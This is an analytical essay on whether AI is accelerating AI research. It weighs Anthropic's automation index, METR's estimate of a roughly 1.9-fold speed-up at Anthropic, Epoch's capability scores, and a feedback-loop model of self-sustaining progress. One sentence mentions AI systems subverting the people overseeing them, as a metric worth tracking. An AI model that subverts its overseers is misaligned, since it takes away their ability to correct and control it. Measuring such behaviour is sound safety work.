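Narrow progress might also suddenly become broad. While trying to raise a benchmark score, an AI system could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it, which would help with almost any job. Weak economic effects before the discovery would then be a poor guide to the effects after it.

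### Automating research or the wider economy

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work, not R&D. Research is a small part of the economy, and much past growth came from giving workers more equipment. If wages are 60% of output and AI does a tenth of all paid work, that work is worth 6% of output, more than almost any country spends on R&D. Erdil and Barnett also argued that research jobs require many skills besides reasoning, so an AI that could do every part of them could already do many other jobs.

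Davidson gives much more weight to research inside AI companies, and his growth model with Halperin and colleagues can reach a singularity with very little automation elsewhere.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of research. A drug researcher has to handle cells and organise trials, so automating the whole job would require capable robots. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so AI could take it over while people still did most physical work. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about where most of AI's economic value comes from, and Davidson could be right about what speeds up AI progress first.

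The rest of the dispute depends largely on compute. If better algorithms are enough, AI companies can accelerate their research with the chips they have. If they need ever larger experiments and training runs, they also need investors to pay for more chips. Investors can do so for a while, but they expect a return from customers who use AI for ordinary work. In that case, automation of the wider economy would have to keep up with automation of research.

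Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the case for settling such questions by experiment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, describe three ways to find out how well research labour can replace compute:

- An AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute. This would be the most direct test, but an expensive one.
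- It could make the experiment cheaper by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.
- It could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be cheapest, but managers might guess wrong.

If doubling the number of researchers sped up progress by 10% and doubling compute sped it up by 60%, compute would be the tighter bottleneck. But the effect of doubling an input can't show what would happen after a much larger increase. A company might have enough chips for twice as many researchers but far too few for a thousand times as many.

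## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

AI companies haven't published any experiment that randomly varies how much AI labour their research teams get. They have published counts of the work AI does and estimates of how much faster it makes people, and outsiders can compare the scores of successive models. These measures can easily give different results. For example, AI could write most of a company's code but hardly speed up its research if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

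### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of the company's AI R&D that its Claude models "lead" while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company chose the method and used its own models to make the ratings, so this is not an independent assessment.

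An index like this can jump when abilities change only a little. For example, if Claude's share of the work in every category rose from 45% in February to 55% in August, and "leading" meant doing more than half, the index would go from zero to 100%.

Even at face value, 26% doesn't imply a large speed-up. If people used to spend 26% of their time on the work that Claude now leads, and Claude did it instantly, research would become about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The full effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

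Anthropic's other well-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared programs) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the essay's finding that engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those lines, each engineer would still have written 1.6 times as many lines themselves as they merged in total in 2024. That is hard to believe, so either Claude's share is well above 80% or lines were counted differently for the two figures. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research.

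The essay also compares Claude with human researchers on research decisions, which are closer to the judgement that AI has seemed to lack. In this test, again the company's own, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI's own measurements are less impressive than the name suggests. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed someone to intervene.

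*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several things that these figures leave out, including how a company divides its research spending between people and capital such as chips, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Spending and time are harder to misread than lines of code. If AI had taken over a quarter of the research, researchers should be spending their time very differently.

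*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) is a rare independent test. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, since an agent that succeeds half the time will fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But the result fits the pattern of AI being much better at carrying out research than at deciding what would make it convincing.

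### How much faster people work

The most rigorous study of how AI affects programmers' speed is now out of date. In spring 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects choose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% more productive.

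The slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, which can work alone for hours. The developers' mistake is still relevant because nearly all the newer evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about 4 times in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing and safety document published with the model. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that by October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at about 12 times, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

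The trend is probably real, but the numbers are unreliable. The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

Even accurate answers could overstate AI's effect on research. Suppose an engineer used to build one tool a week and now builds twelve. If eleven of those tools would not have been worth a week's work, the value of the engineer's output has risen less than twelvefold.

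### METR's investigation at Anthropic

It is therefore better to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far from outside an AI company. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied training data, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

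The central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for other sources of error, is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If the effects of the different causes add up, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

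At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that used to take a year now takes a little over six months. This is a large change for a company to make in a year, but it isn't yet an intelligence explosion. Employees told METR that research still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison, which would make the current pace look faster than it is. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI improves fastest.

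Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement as a result. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticised the lack of rigour and pointed to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but that doesn't rule out growth in compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

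Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a figure above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) gives that card's estimate as at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

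Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That gives it a reason to understate the figure, but a company about to sell shares to the public also benefits from appearing to make fast progress, so it isn't obvious which way Anthropic would tend to err. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration.

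### Whether public scores show a speed-up

METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Doing well on hard benchmarks raises a score more than doing equally well on easy ones. Like chess rating points, ECI points have no meaning apart from the results they predict.

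Epoch's public index shows steady growth, with no recent doubling of pace. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best score would have reached about 178 by September 2026.

Both findings could be right. METR studied only Anthropic, which could have sped up while other companies didn't. METR also counted three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the trend was otherwise unchanged.

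But secrecy only delays public evidence of a speed-up. If companies always release models three months after finishing them, public scores will accelerate three months after internal ones. If public scores keep rising by 14 to 16 points a year through 2027, that would therefore be strong evidence that METR's doubling was temporary, specific to Anthropic or an error.

If Anthropic's index behaves like Epoch's, a doubling of overall progress without faster growth in compute means that algorithms are improving more than three times as fast as before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which adds 9 points, and efficiency about threefold, which adds 7. The total of 16 points a year is close to what Epoch observes. To double that to 32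 with the same growth in compute, better algorithms would have to add 23 points a year instead of 7.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A faster pace doesn't show that the acceleration can continue without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by multiplying three numbers:

returns to research × index points gained from efficiency × research effort gained per index point > 1

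They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. The second number is 6.5, the points added when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The last number, e, is the one they couldn't find in existing studies, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × e > 1, so e > 0.15

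Each additional index point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the gain Anthropic's staff claimed. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56, a little over half the required level.

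At this strength, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. If efficiency doubles, the index rises by 4.5 points and research effort by 48%. The extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 48%, which leads to further gains of 25%, then 13%, and so on. Together with the first doubling, these gains raise efficiency nearly fivefold.

The loop can therefore have a large effect without being self-sustaining. If people and chips keep increasing as before, a loop of 0.56 would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it (1/(1 − 0.56)), so METR's doubling is compatible with a loop well below the self-sustaining threshold.

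The result depends on several assumptions that could easily be wrong. The table shows the result when one of them changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 4% | 0.28 |
| People's work makes up only a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
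| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 19% | 1.13 |
| Efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 1.18 |

The second and third rows reflect the weakness of the fourfold figure. It is self-reported and describes people's own work rather than all the inputs to research, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort depends on each input in proportion to its cost, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold. The fourfold figure also comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

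The fourth row may be the most important, because an average over 16 points can hide a loop that has recently become much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think e is rising, noting that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The October poll at Anthropic would also suggest that e is rising, if it were reliable. Productivity supposedly doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, which would meet the condition if those models were less than 4.5 points apart.

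The last row concerns the returns to research. The 2024 estimate of threefold growth in efficiency covers only the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. A newer estimate that includes later training and other improvements is tenfold. That would raise the returns to about 2.1 and put the loop over the threshold.

But research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would mean the returns are lower. Cunningham and colleagues left out the growing number of AI systems doing research because they didn't know how much companies spend on them. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. If AI systems made up a tenth of research spending and their number grew 100-fold in a year, the returns would be about 0.76 instead of 1.

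The calculation also treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, which would be wrong if the best algorithms work mainly at large scale. It combines human researchers, AI researchers and the chips used for experiments into a single measure of research effort, and estimates the returns to that effort as if growth had been steady. It leaves out money, so the loop would be stronger than calculated if AI revenue paid for extra chips.

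Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the first deserves little confidence because the table shows that plausible inputs put the feedback anywhere from a fifth of the required strength to slightly above it.

Their paper suggests another way to estimate e that relies less on what employees say. Older research implies that one more index point is worth roughly as much as 16% to 35% more AI researchers. If that is right and the returns are 1, even the upper end meets the condition only if running AI researchers takes just over half of a company's research budget, and the lower end can't meet it at all. The estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models, but it shows why the spending figures that companies keep private would be so useful.

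### Estimates from sceptics

Naam is more pessimistic about the loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. With the other numbers that Cunningham and colleagues use, AI would have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This range is close to the lower half of METR's survey, and also to the overall effect of a fourfold gain in a company where people provide a third of the research effort. The two estimates may therefore reflect a disagreement more about how much AI has helped so far than about how AI research works.

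Naam also argued that no acceleration was visible, but METR's findings weaken that argument. His main point, that research has diminishing returns at every stage, doesn't depend on it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to let them solve harder ones. He admits that few experiments have tested this.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research budgets. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they accept that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Costs would rise this way whenever ideas get harder to find, whether or not AI can supply the extra effort. Their argument is stronger for the next few years, when companies still have to pay for every additional chip.

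The writer Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving research problems. AI research does often progress by trying many fairly simple ideas, which AI systems can do without tiring. But testing an idea about large models, unlike checking a proof, is expensive, so the comparison works best for the parts of AI research that small experiments can settle.

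### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

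The company researchers may know more because they use the best models, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism, and we can't tell which from this sample. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or recommendations from other participants. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than most AI researchers, so 20 out of 25 doesn't imply 80% of the field.

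Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole projects by itself. Anthropic now seems to be between the first two stages. The speed has surprised some forecasters. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

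Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research models to themselves. They thought companies would want to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce chips for their own research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Others expected that companies would have to release their models to earn revenue. METR's finding already depends partly on three models that the public can't use, so anyone who judges the pace of AI research by released products may notice a change late.
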